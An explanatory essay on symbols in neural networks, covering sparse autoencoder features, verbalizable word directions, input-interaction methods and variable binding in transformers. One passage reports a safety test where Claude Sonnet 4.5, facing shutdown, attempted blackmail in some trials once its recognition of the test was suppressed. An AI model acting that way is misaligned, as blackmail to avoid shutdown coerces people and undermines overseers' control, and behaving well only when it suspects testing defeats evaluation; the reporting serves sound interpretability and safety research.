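Turning a feature up changes what a model writes. According to *Towards Monosemanticity*, activating a feature for Arabic script made the small model produce Arabic, and activating one for base64, a way of encoding data as text, made it produce base64. When Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the output in a way that fits its label. Neither the top 60 photographs nor the removal experiments had shown this for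 the butterfly unit. But ten times the maximum is far outside the range the model reaches by itself, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use.

To test selectivity, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples in which each feature was active on whether they matched its description. Because the ratings covered only examples in which the feature was active, they don't show whether the bridge feature is sometimes inactive when the bridge is present, which is how the butterfly unit failed. The researchers had also chosen these features because they were easy to interpret.

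Later work traced how features affect each other. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable stand-in built from features, and mapped which features contributed to an answer. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and contributed to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

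The rest of the computation produced the correct capital for whichever state the researchers supplied. This is the best evidence so far from a deep network that learned features can combine. But Lindsey and colleagues said that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples were among the successes.

### Features that split or go missing

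The number of features depends on the dictionary size researchers choose. In the small model, one base64 feature in a small dictionary became three in a larger one, each with a narrower role. Raising vigilance in ART has a similar effect. Bricken and colleagues found that split features still form families, so a defender could say that a larger dictionary shows the same things in finer detail.

A bigger dictionary also leaves a larger share of its features unused. In Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 65% in the largest. Moving from 4 million to 34 million features made the dictionary about eight times larger but gave only about four times as many working features. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features.

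David Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed that when a feature splits, the general feature often fails to activate in some cases it appears to cover. Without these gaps, splitting would be fairly harmless. In their study of features for the first letter of a word, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active for most such words, but not for "short", which had its own feature. They called this "absorption" and found it across hundreds of autoencoders.

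The penalty on active features explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" activates both at strength 1. Using a separate feature for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" feature's direction instead points halfway between the two, that feature alone can reconstruct the activity at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore lowers the penalty by switching off the general feature for exactly those words that have a specific one.

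This is worse for a reader than a vague label, because the top examples for "starts with S" would all be correct and none would suggest the exceptions. An engineer who used a feature for "dangerous chemicals" as an alarm might find that it did not activate for the best-known chemical, because that one had its own feature. Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reduced absorption by training nested dictionaries, in which the smallest group of features has to reconstruct the activity without the rest, which helps keep those features general.

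### Different seeds and untrained models

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random starting numbers. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. Changing the order of the training data had a similar effect on Fuzzy ARTMAP, but those were categories the network itself had learned. Here the model being studied stayed the same, so the differences must come from the method used to find its features.

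*Towards Monosemanticity* had reported that autoencoders trained on different models found mostly similar features, more similar to each other than to the neurons of their own model. Both findings can be true, since Bricken and colleagues used a much smaller model and smaller dictionaries, and a core of common features could recur while the rest vary. Paulo and Belrose don't consider the variable features useless. They suggest treating a dictionary as one practical way of dividing up a model's activity, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. This is reasonable, but it means that finding a feature in one dictionary isn't enough to show that the model has a matching category.

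Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A standard automated method for describing features scored the resulting features about as highly as those from trained models. Some readable structure is already in the text. The same word always enters the model as the same list of numbers, and a random network will pass much of that structure on.

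So a feature that a person can describe may reveal more about the text than about what the model has learned. The usual reply is that the features from random models were mostly simple and tied to particular words, and that nobody would expect a random model to have a feature for security flaws in code. Heap and colleagues agree that the difference lies in abstraction. They recommend that researchers measure abstraction and always compare with a random model, because the usual scores missed this difference.

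### Whether simpler methods work better

Someone who only wants to control a model may not need a dictionary of its features. AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues (2025), compared ways of making two of Google's Gemma models write about a chosen concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while turning up a sparse autoencoder feature scored less than 0.2.

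The benchmark also tested how well each method could detect a concept in text. A simple method takes the model's average activity on texts that contain the concept and subtracts its average on texts that don't. This method scored about 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for the autoencoder features, where guessing would score 0.5.

Dana Arad and colleagues (2025) answered part of this criticism. They found that the features that respond most to a concept are often not the ones that make a model write about it. When they chose features by their effect on the output, steering improved two to three times. This helps engineers, but it complicates the view that a feature is a symbol, because the feature that responds to a thing and the feature that produces its name would then be different.

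A better defence of dictionaries is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. The simple methods need someone to name the concept first, and network dissection could not find concepts missing from its labelled images. AxBench didn't test for this advantage.

Within one dictionary, a sparse autoencoder feature passes the identity test and partly passes the other four. It fails to activate on some instances of the concept it refers to, and its causal role may not match its label at normal activation strengths. It combines with other features in the cases researchers have traced. Even with a clear description of the feature, a reader may not be able to predict when it will be active.

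### Representations a model can put into words

The newest work, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), starts from the model's vocabulary instead of a dictionary of unnamed features. It looks for states inside Claude models that make the model ready to output a particular word, whether or not it does.

Their method measures what a small change at one layer would do to the final layer, at the same point in the text and at every later point. It averages this over 1,000 prompts:

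J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activity by J, then applying the step the model normally uses to turn its final activity into words, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary and so a ranked list of words. Averaging over many prompts separates a general readiness to say "spider" from the effects "spider" has in one particular sentence. Each word also gets its own direction, which the researchers can use to change the model's activity as well as read it.

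For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the list in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activity and left everything else alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

In 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the exchange produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The direction for "ant" might already contain some "6", so Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the hidden step took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer.

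To compare these directions with the rest of the activity, the researchers estimated how the model represented each hidden step without using the new method. They then split the estimate into a part the word directions could account for and a remainder. The first part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers stopped it from influencing the word directions later in the computation.

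Another experiment is closer to the combination test. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China in several different sentences, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. They made similar swaps with other countries, months, animals and number words. The swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model doesn't use word directions when it calculates with small numbers.

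### A readable word that isn't in use

A word's presence in the list doesn't show that the model is using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with one of several tasks, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activity.

| Task | Normal output | Output after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
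| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it does, to French) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the list about equally often in every task. It controlled the answer when the model had to name the language or reason about it, but had almost no effect on the other two tasks. The same pattern appeared with eight passages. The model must have a second representation of the language that it uses to write and that this method doesn't show.

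A person reading the list would see the same word in all four cases and might well give it as the reason for each output, but that explanation would be faithful for only two of them. The same state can pass the causal role test in one task and fail it in another, so the test has to be repeated for each task.

Removing the ten most active word directions at each point gave a similar split. When the researchers did this over a wide range of layers, the model almost completely lost its ability to answer questions with a hidden step. It could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions nearly as well as before. Its performance on arithmetic problems dropped much less if it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them in its activity.

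The method has helped to explain Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in a safety test. The model acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As it read, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the list. The model normally attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, but it did so in 13 when the researchers removed the directions for such words. Its good conduct therefore depended partly on recognising a test, although even without that recognition it did not attempt blackmail in most trials.

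These word directions do better on the five tests than anything else found inside a deep network so far. They recur, they stand for things that aren't in the text, they can serve in several different computations, and changing one often has the effect its name suggests. They are also almost guaranteed to be readable, because their names are words from the model's own vocabulary.

Lists from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some lists even from the middle layers. The method can name only what fits in a single token, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, shows up as two separate words. The directions account for at most 10% of the variance in activity at any layer, so they leave out most of what the model represents.

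The evidence is also very recent and comes from the company that makes the models. Anthropic invited outside comments, including one from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers and say that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it isn't a replication by another laboratory.

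Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a list of active features is probably too simple a description of what the model represents. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the list doesn't show which belongs with which, or whether the model represents those connections at all.

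## Explaining an output by combinations of input parts

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University looks for symbols among combinations of input parts, not among features inside the network. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) use the example sentence "he is a green hand". A green hand is a beginner, which neither word means alone. If a network's output depends on the two words appearing together, Li and Zhang say the network has encoded the pair as a symbolic concept.

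A "symbol" in this sense is a set of input parts, such as words or image patches, that affects the output only when all of them are present.

### How to calculate an interaction

To look for such sets, researchers hide some parts of an input, run the network and record its output. They write v(T) for the output when only the parts in the set T are showing. It is a single number, usually the log odds that the network gives to the correct class. The interaction of a set S is

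I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of parts in S. The formula adds the outputs for subsets that lack an even number of those parts and subtracts the outputs for subsets that lack an odd number. It comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi used it in 1963.

| Parts showing | Output | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
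| b | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| a and b | 5 | 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 |

Each part adds 1 by itself, so if they didn't interact, the two together would give 2. They give 5, so the interaction is the extra 3.

The interactions again add up to the output (1 + 1 + 3 = 5). *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this works for any number of parts, whichever of them are hidden. But the proof doesn't depend on anything about the network. Four arbitrary numbers, such as 0, 7, 2 and 4, decompose just as exactly, with an interaction of −5 for the pair. So an exact decomposition isn't evidence that a network has learned symbols.

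Li and Zhang themselves raise the objection that an interaction could be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output, and they propose four checks. If interactions are real concepts, a few of them should account for each output. The same ones should recur in other samples of the same class and in other networks trained on the same task, and each should consistently count for or against a class.

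### What Li and Zhang found

Their experiments covered tic-tac-toe boards, wifi signal strengths, handwritten digits, faces with and without glasses, photographs of birds, and 3D shapes such as motorbikes. The networks ranged from five-layer networks to standard image classifiers and PointNet, which classifies 3D shapes. They called an interaction salient if its effect was more than 5% of the size of the largest effect in the same sample.

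Each sample had about 20–80 salient interactions. A tic-tac-toe board's nine squares form 512 possible sets, so most sets had almost no effect. For a single class, a dictionary of 30–100 interactions typically covered at least 60–80% of each sample's salient interactions, using a stricter threshold of 10%. When the researchers compared two networks, about 50% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, and this share rose to 95% as they restricted the comparison to stronger interactions. For random sets, it was usually below 5%. On average, an interaction pushed the output in the same direction in more than 80% of the samples where it was salient, compared with about 50% if the direction were random.

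The most persuasive results come from failed networks that Li and Zhang trained on wifi data with wrong labels or added noise. In these networks, fewer interactions recurred across samples, and their directions were less consistent, than in networks trained on clean data. The formula decomposes the failed networks' outputs just as exactly, so recurrence and consistency must depend on what a network has learned.

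Results from newer experiments are more mixed. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, report that a dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient ones in faces with glasses and 68.7% in motorbikes. With nine parts and the two kinds of interaction they now use, there are 1,024 candidates, so a random dictionary of that size would cover about 10%. They also trained two copies of one image classifier on separate halves of a dataset. Measured by strength, only 42.7% of the first copy's positive effects and 31.6% of its negative effects also appeared in the second. The overlap was above 70% for single parts but 32.75% for sets of six, even though large combinations look most like concepts and least like a list of important parts.

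In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of language models on the same prompts. The models shared only 2–22 interactions per prompt, while 58–78 belonged to one model alone, so at most slightly more than a quarter were shared. But the shared interactions were stronger and mostly pushed the same way, and between the more advanced models they accounted for about 61–77% of the prediction score. Lou and colleagues think the unshared interactions behave like noise, because their positive and negative effects largely cancel.

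That cancellation holds for the full prompt but may not hold for a changed one. Suppose "a and b" has an effect of 2 and "a and c" an effect of −2. The two cancel when all three words are present. If someone removes c, the effect of 2 remains, so a reader who had dismissed both effects as noise would mispredict the model's response. The researchers also chose to explain a word that both models ranked highly, which favoured agreement.

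### When interactions have to be sparse

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to explain why salient interactions are so few. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- No interaction involves more than M parts.
- On average, the output doesn't fall as more parts are shown.
- The average output doesn't collapse when parts are hidden. With m′ parts showing, it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m parts showing, for some positive constant p.

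For example, if p is 1, showing five parts out of ten must preserve at least half of the score, and if p is 1.5, at least 35%. In the three language models tested, p was about 0.9–1.5.

The average output for each number of visible parts depends only on a few totals: the combined effect of all single parts, of all pairs, of all sets of three, and so on. If the average grows gradually as more parts become visible, these totals can't be very large. When a total is modest, only a few of its interactions can be strong, unless positive and negative ones cancel. For example, four strong pairs with effects of 5, 4, −4 and −4 have a total of only 1. Ren and colleagues therefore divide their limit by η, the proportion of the effects left after cancellation, which is 1/17 in this example.

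None of the three assumptions rules out cancellation. Measuring η also requires calculating the interactions, and anyone who has done that can count them directly. The theorem is more useful for explaining why sparsity is common than for testing whether a particular network has it.

Ren and colleagues checked the theorem on 1,000 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset. They used ten words from each sentence, which gives 1,024 possible sets of words.

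| Model | Sentences that met the second assumption | Average salient interactions | Average upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

The limits are loose, but well below 1,024. Sentences that broke the second assumption still had only 43–80 salient interactions on average, so sparsity doesn't require that assumption. The first assumption was very weak in this test because, with M equal to nine, it excluded only the interaction among all ten words.

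The 2026 version drops the first and third assumptions and instead requires the average output to change smoothly as parts are added. Zhang and colleagues still could not derive η, so they measured it. It was above 0.1 in 96.6% of samples from language models and 86.9% of those from image classifiers. When η is 0.1, cancellation makes the limit ten times higher.

The direct evidence is stronger than the theorem. Across image classifiers, language models and PointNet, the average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1. The 100 strongest interactions reproduced the outputs for every pattern of hidden input parts with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. An input with ten parts has 1,024 such outputs, and 100 interactions couldn't normally reproduce that many unrelated numbers.

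### Why "and" and not some other rule

The number of interactions also depends on the kind of rule researchers use to describe the outputs. Suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of parts is showing and 0 otherwise. The formula gives 1 for every single part, −2 for every pair, 4 for every set of three, and so on, doubling in size and switching sign with each added part. Every set therefore has a nonzero interaction, even though the rule is simple. Ren and colleagues list this as a case where sparsity fails, and argue that it isn't typical of classification.

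*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of description, built from terms that depend on whether the number of hidden parts in a set is odd or even. The odd-number rule then needs only one term and a constant, but a rule that requires all ten parts to be present needs 1,024. *ProxySPEX* (2025) shows how to convert one kind of description into the other.

Kang and colleagues also found that a small number of terms could reproduce a language model's outputs well. This result from outside Zhang's group supports the view that these outputs have a simple structure, but not the more specific claim that the simple pieces are sets joined by "and". Kang and colleagues used their own terms instead of the group's partly because the group's kind of description amplifies noise. Ren and colleagues calculated that the variance of random noise in the outputs is multiplied by 2^|S|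 in the interaction of a set S, or by 1,024 for a set of ten.

AND interactions are also a clumsy way to describe alternatives. If any one of ten blue patches is enough for a network to recognise the sky, the formula needs all 1,023 non-empty sets of those patches. Li and Zhang's technical note, *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023), therefore adds OR interactions, which take effect when at least one part of a set is present.

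This makes the description shorter but no longer unique. In the first example, an OR effect of 1 and an AND effect of 4 for the pair give the same outputs, 0, 1, 1 and 5, as the original three interactions. Zhang and colleagues choose among exact or nearly exact descriptions by minimising the total size of the effects. Here both totals are 5, so the method can't determine whether the pair's AND effect is 3 or 4.

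Some of the sparsity comes from the fitting. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), another of the group's papers, describes how the method learns the split between AND and OR with a loss that favours few interactions. The method also learns a small noise term and removes it. The group can reply that the result still has to match the network. In the 2026 experiments, the two could differ by at most 2% of the average change in output between hiding all the selected parts and showing them.

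### Choosing the parts and hiding them

Someone has to decide what counts as a part. People had marked nine parts on the motorbikes, including the seat, the light and the front wheel. For text, Zhang and colleagues picked meaningful words or phrases by hand, while Lou and colleagues picked ten meaningful words at random from each prompt. An interaction can include only the chosen parts, so a network that responded to the gap between the wheels would appear to respond to some combination of the nine parts.

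In the sparsity experiments with photographs, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer of the network into 25 blocks. They hid or showed only the ten with the strongest average activity and left the other 15 visible throughout. The output for "nothing showing" was therefore computed with 15 blocks still visible, and the interactions explain only what the other ten added.

The number of parts has to be small because the method needs an output for every subset. Ten parts require 1,024 outputs, and 20 require more than a million. All 25 blocks would have required about 34 million, so the researchers merged them into 13 when they needed to cover the whole layer. Kang and colleagues' method can handle about 1,000 parts because it assumes that few terms matter and searches for those without trying every subset. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately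 treat "never" and "fails" as positive, while theirs identifies the pair as a double negative.

Hiding a part of the input also means replacing it with something. Li and Zhang replaced pixels in handwritten digits with zero, values in tables with their averages, and points in a 3D shape with its centre. A different replacement can change the interaction even if the network stays the same. If the output for *a* alone were 2 instead of 1, the interaction in the first example would fall from 3 to 2, although the complete input would still give 5. Ren and colleagues mention that the group has used sparsity to choose replacement values. That may be a sensible way to get a short explanation, but the resulting sparsity is weaker evidence that the network works with a few concepts.

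### Something the network uses, or a description of its outputs

Zhang's group has sometimes claimed that interactions reveal a network's reasoning. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2023) argues that interactions encode the same logic as the network because they reproduce its output for every masked input. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) lists four properties that it says guarantee a faithful explanation, including sparsity and this match with the network's outputs.

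The conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula uses only outputs. If two networks give the same outputs whichever parts of the input are hidden, they have the same AND interactions, even if they compute those outputs differently. One might detect "green hand" as a phrase while the other looks up the answer in a stored table. Similarly, if the XOR network with the swapped digits also agreed with a correct network when digits were hidden, their interactions would be identical, so nobody could discover the swap from them.

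Zhang and colleagues suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because interactions, unlike individual neurons, carry over between networks. But networks trained on the same task tend to give similar outputs, which can produce similar interactions even if the networks compute those outputs differently. To show that a network treats two words as a unit, researchers would need to find an internal state that forms when both words are present, then change that state, as others did when they replaced "spider" with "ant".

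Zhang and colleagues now take a more modest position. They describe their method as projecting whatever patterns the network has onto AND and OR interactions, and accept that other representations are possible. On this view, an interaction is a compact and often accurate summary of how hiding parts of one input changes the output. It can correctly show which parts mattered without describing how the network combined them.

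Interactions pass the identity test when parts can be matched across inputs, as they can for motorbikes. They refer to combinations of parts, but only parts that a researcher has defined, and they fail the combination test because their effects are just added together. Hiding parts shows that the input has a causal role, but the method identifies no internal state to test. Some interactions are also more readable than others. In Li and Zhang's motorbike example, the light, front wheel and middle frame together raised the score, while the handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it. The parts in both combinations are easy to recognize, but it is hard to see why the second combination should lower the score.

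## Variables and binding in transformers

An interaction is a set of words, so it doesn't record their order. "Anna", "pushes" and "Ben" form the same set whether Anna pushes Ben or Ben pushes Anna. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of their day had a similar problem, and that it ruled them out as models of the mind.

### Who pushed whom

A network with one node each for Anna, Ben and pushing would activate all three whether Anna pushed Ben or Ben pushed Anna. The networks that learned "zebra" had the same problem with a horse chasing a turtle. More accurate categories wouldn't help, because the networks lack a temporary link between each person and a role. Researchers call making such links "binding".

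One repair is to have separate nodes for "Anna as doer" and "Anna as receiver", and the same for everyone else. Fodor and Pylyshyn considered and rejected this kind of repair. Separate nodes work for one event at a time, but if Anna pushes Ben while Ben kicks Carl, the active nodes are the same as if Anna kicks Ben while Ben pushes Carl. A designer could add a node for each complete event, but then "Anna pushes Ben" and "Ben pushes Anna" would have nothing in common except the designer's labels.

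Anyone who can think that Anna pushes Ben also seems able to think that Ben pushes Anna. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity and explained it by saying that thoughts have parts. The two thoughts contain the same parts in the same structure, with Anna and Ben swapped, so whatever lets a person form one also lets them form the other. An engineer could train a network to represent both events, but could just as easily train it to represent only one, so a network that represented both would do so by an accident of its training.

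They made a related argument from productivity. People can understand "Anna pushes Ben", "Carl knows that Anna pushes Ben", "Dora doubts that Carl knows that Anna pushes Ben", and so on with no obvious limit. But any list of categories is finite. The combination test comes mainly from these arguments.

### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied in 1990 with a way to bind roles to their fillers using only patterns of activity. He represented each role and each filler as a list of numbers. To bind a role to its filler, he multiplied every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives their tensor product. Adding up the tensor products for all the bindings gives a pattern for the whole event.

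Let Anna be (1, 2), Ben (3, 1), the pusher's role (1, 1), and the role of the person pushed (1, −1). Each product is a grid of two rows, separated here by a slash.

| Event | Pusher's binding | Binding of the person pushed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna pushes Ben | 1, 1 / 2, 2 | 3, −3 / 1, −1 | 4, −2 / 3, 1 |
| Ben pushes Anna | 3, 3 / 1, 1 | 1, −1 / 2, −2 | 4, 2 / 3, −1 |

Adding Anna to Ben without roles would give (4, 3) whoever did the pushing. With roles, the two sums differ, so a later part of the network can recover who pushed whom. To find the pusher, it multiplies each row entry by entry by the pusher's role, adds the products in that row and divides by 2. The first grid gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which are Anna's numbers. The second gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which are Ben's.

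The recovery is exact because the two roles are perpendicular. The method needs many units. If each filler has 100 numbers and each role has 10, one level of binding needs 1,000 units, and nesting one event inside another, as in "Carl knows that Anna pushes Ben", needs 10,000.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky with a dilemma. In a written sentence, the word "Anna" is physically present and can have effects, but Anna's numbers do not appear in the grid 4, −2 / 3, 1. If the network still works by using Anna as a part, it implements a symbol system, and the symbolic theory is still the right account of thought. If it doesn't, systematicity remains unexplained, because a network need not represent events as tensor products.

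The point about effects seems weak. If someone subtracted the product for Anna as pusher from the sum and added the one for Carl, the part of the network that recovers the pusher would give Carl. When exchanging a component has the expected result, that component has as much causal role as the tests in this field can detect. The point about explanation is harder to answer, since Smolensky chose the tensor products himself. But symbols don't guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer could write a rule that allows Anna to push people but never to be pushed.

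### Lists of lists in ART

Grossberg uses working memory to handle the problem of order. In *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence*, he describes how a learner holds a sentence in working memory and then compresses it into a "list chunk", a category at the next level that responds selectively to that sentence. The learner can hold several list chunks in a second working memory and compress them again, so a category at one level might represent a sentence and one at a higher level might represent a sequence of sentences in a story.

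In Grossberg's models, the strength of a word's activity records its place in the sequence. "Anna pushes Ben" might give Anna an activity of 0.5, "pushes" 0.3 and Ben 0.2. "Ben pushes Anna" would swap Anna's and Ben's values. To recall the sentence, the network outputs the most active word, suppresses it and moves to the next. This level of the model has reusable parts, since both sentences use the same node for Anna, and it can tell the sentences apart by their different activities.

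Compression could lose the difference between the two sentences. If fuzzy ART did the compressing, a category that had learned the first sentence would match the second at 0.8, so the two could share a category at any vigilance up to 0.8. With fast learning, that category would then cover both orders. Grossberg's networks for list chunks work differently, and he intends them to be selective, but the example shows that selectivity needs its own mechanism.

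Even a perfectly selective list chunk names a whole sequence, so learning one for "Anna pushes Ben" doesn't produce one for "Ben pushes Anna". With 20 people and 10 verbs, working memory needs only 30 word categories to hold any of the 20 × 19 × 10 = 3,800 sentences about one person acting on another. The next level would need 3,800 list chunks, each learned separately. The network can read a list chunk back out into its words, but while the chunk stands in for the sentence at a higher level, nothing at that level can replace Anna with Carl.

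List chunks can be reused to some extent. The chunk for "the red ball" could appear in many longer lists, much as a phrase can appear in many sentences. Repeated compression therefore builds larger parts out of smaller ones, which the simplest ART network can't do, but the result is still an ordered list.

A word's position also isn't the same as its role. "Ben was pushed by Anna" begins with Ben, like "Ben pushes Anna", but describes the opposite event. The associations Grossberg describes between sentences and scenes could link each sentence to the right scene individually. To understand a new sentence of the same form, the learner would also need to know which position goes with which role.

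Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that learned categories supply at most the vocabulary. The reusable parts in Grossberg's account come from working memory, so the larger architecture, rather than the categories themselves, partly passes the combination test.

### A transformer that learned to follow assignments

Smolensky and Grossberg both designed the machinery that keeps track of order or role. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, asked whether a network could learn to bind without such machinery. They trained a small transformer on short programs such as this one:

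a = 7; c = 4; b = a; d = b; what is d?

The answer is 7, because d takes its value from b, and b from a. The line about c is a distraction. The real programs had 16 assignments and a final question, which took one to four steps to answer. They used the 26 letters as variables and the digits 0 to 9 as values. Since any letter could have any value, the network couldn't learn a fixed value for d and had to work it out anew for each program.

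The network had 12 layers and learned from 450,000 programs. Its accuracy rose in three phases:

- For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time.
- Accuracy then jumped to 56%, as the network learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often worked because the numbers at the start of long chains tended to come early in the program.
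- Between about 34,000 and 105,000 steps, it learned to follow the chains, and accuracy on 49,000 new programs rose above 99.9%.

To find out how the trained network followed a chain, Wu and his co-authors ran it on two programs that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. They copied activity from the first run into the second, one layer and position at a time, and checked whether the second run's answer changed to the first program's number. In the example above, this would trace the 7 from the first line to the "a" in "b = a", then to the "b" in "d = b", then to the "d" in the question, and then to the position where the network gives its answer.

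Attention heads carried the number from each link to the next. One head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reused some of its components instead of learning each step separately.

The network also kept variables' names separate from their values. At a given position, 10 components of the activity were enough to identify the number, and 26 were enough to identify the variable's name. Swapping only the number components changed the answer as expected in 92% of trials, and swapping only the name components did so in 87%. This is close to the single pattern of activity Smolensky wanted, from which a network can use the name and the value separately, but here the pattern came from training.

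The network never lost the first-line shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it usually moved the number straight to the final position instead of following the chain. It followed the chain when the shortcut would fail. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network built its general method on top of the shortcut. So "it looked up b, then a" faithfully explains only some of its correct answers.

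The trace is also incomplete. In one analysis of four-step chains, the signal disappeared after the second link, although the network still answered correctly. The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, so 99.9% accuracy doesn't show how the network would handle a chain of ten steps.

### Attention heads that turn words into variables

A network trained on nothing but assignments might be expected to learn something like variables. Large language models learn from ordinary text, so finding variables in them would be more surprising. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for them using a task that psychologists had given to seven-month-old infants. The model sees two complete examples of a pattern and has to finish a third:

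lamp river lamp; stone bread stone; cloud fork …

The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "cloud". In the other version, ABB, the examples would be "lamp river river" and "stone bread bread", and the answer would be "fork". The researchers chose the words at random, so knowing which words usually occur together doesn't help. Llama-3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, was right 95% of the time.

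Yang and co-authors propose that the model does this in three stages, each with its own attention heads. An attention head compares the activity at one position with activity at earlier positions and copies information from those that match.

*Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, work on the last word of each example. When an example begins and ends with "lamp", they match the second "lamp" to the first and pass on the first one's position, largely leaving out the word itself. The result is the same for "stone bread stone", and the researchers call this result the variable A.

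*Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, operate at the end of the unfinished example. They collect the variable at the end of each earlier example, which is A both times, and predict that the next variable is also A.

*Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, use A to fetch the word that has that role in the current example, "cloud".

The main evidence comes from exchanging activity between prompts. "Lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but the last word is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying the activity at that position from one prompt to the other should change nothing if the activity holds only the word, but should switch the model from one pattern to the other if it holds the variable. The early and middle heads had the effect expected of variables. A second kind of exchange, which kept the pattern and swapped the words, identified the later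 heads.

Removing the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of a correct answer to zero. When the researchers instead removed heads with the weakest effects from the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to get the same result. They also trained a simple classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the output of the early and middle heads, and it was over 98% accurate on words that weren't in its training data.

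The same search in 12 more models found all three kinds of head in every model that did well on the task, all of them from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. Four versions of GPT-2, an older model, did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. The three stages also appeared in letter-sequence puzzles and in verbal analogies based on synonyms or antonyms. But the heads that mattered for one kind of verbal analogy often differed from those that mattered for another task, so the stages may recur without one set of heads handling variables in general.

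These experiments may show something simpler than a symbol for A. In this task, the last word of an example is an A exactly when the pattern is ABA, so the same activity could represent either "this word is an A" or "repeat the first word". The middle heads were largely the same ones that produce "function vectors", patterns that represent which task a prompt calls for, which also fits the simpler reading. Even so, an instruction to repeat the first word, whatever it is, separates a position from its contents, which a category node can't do.

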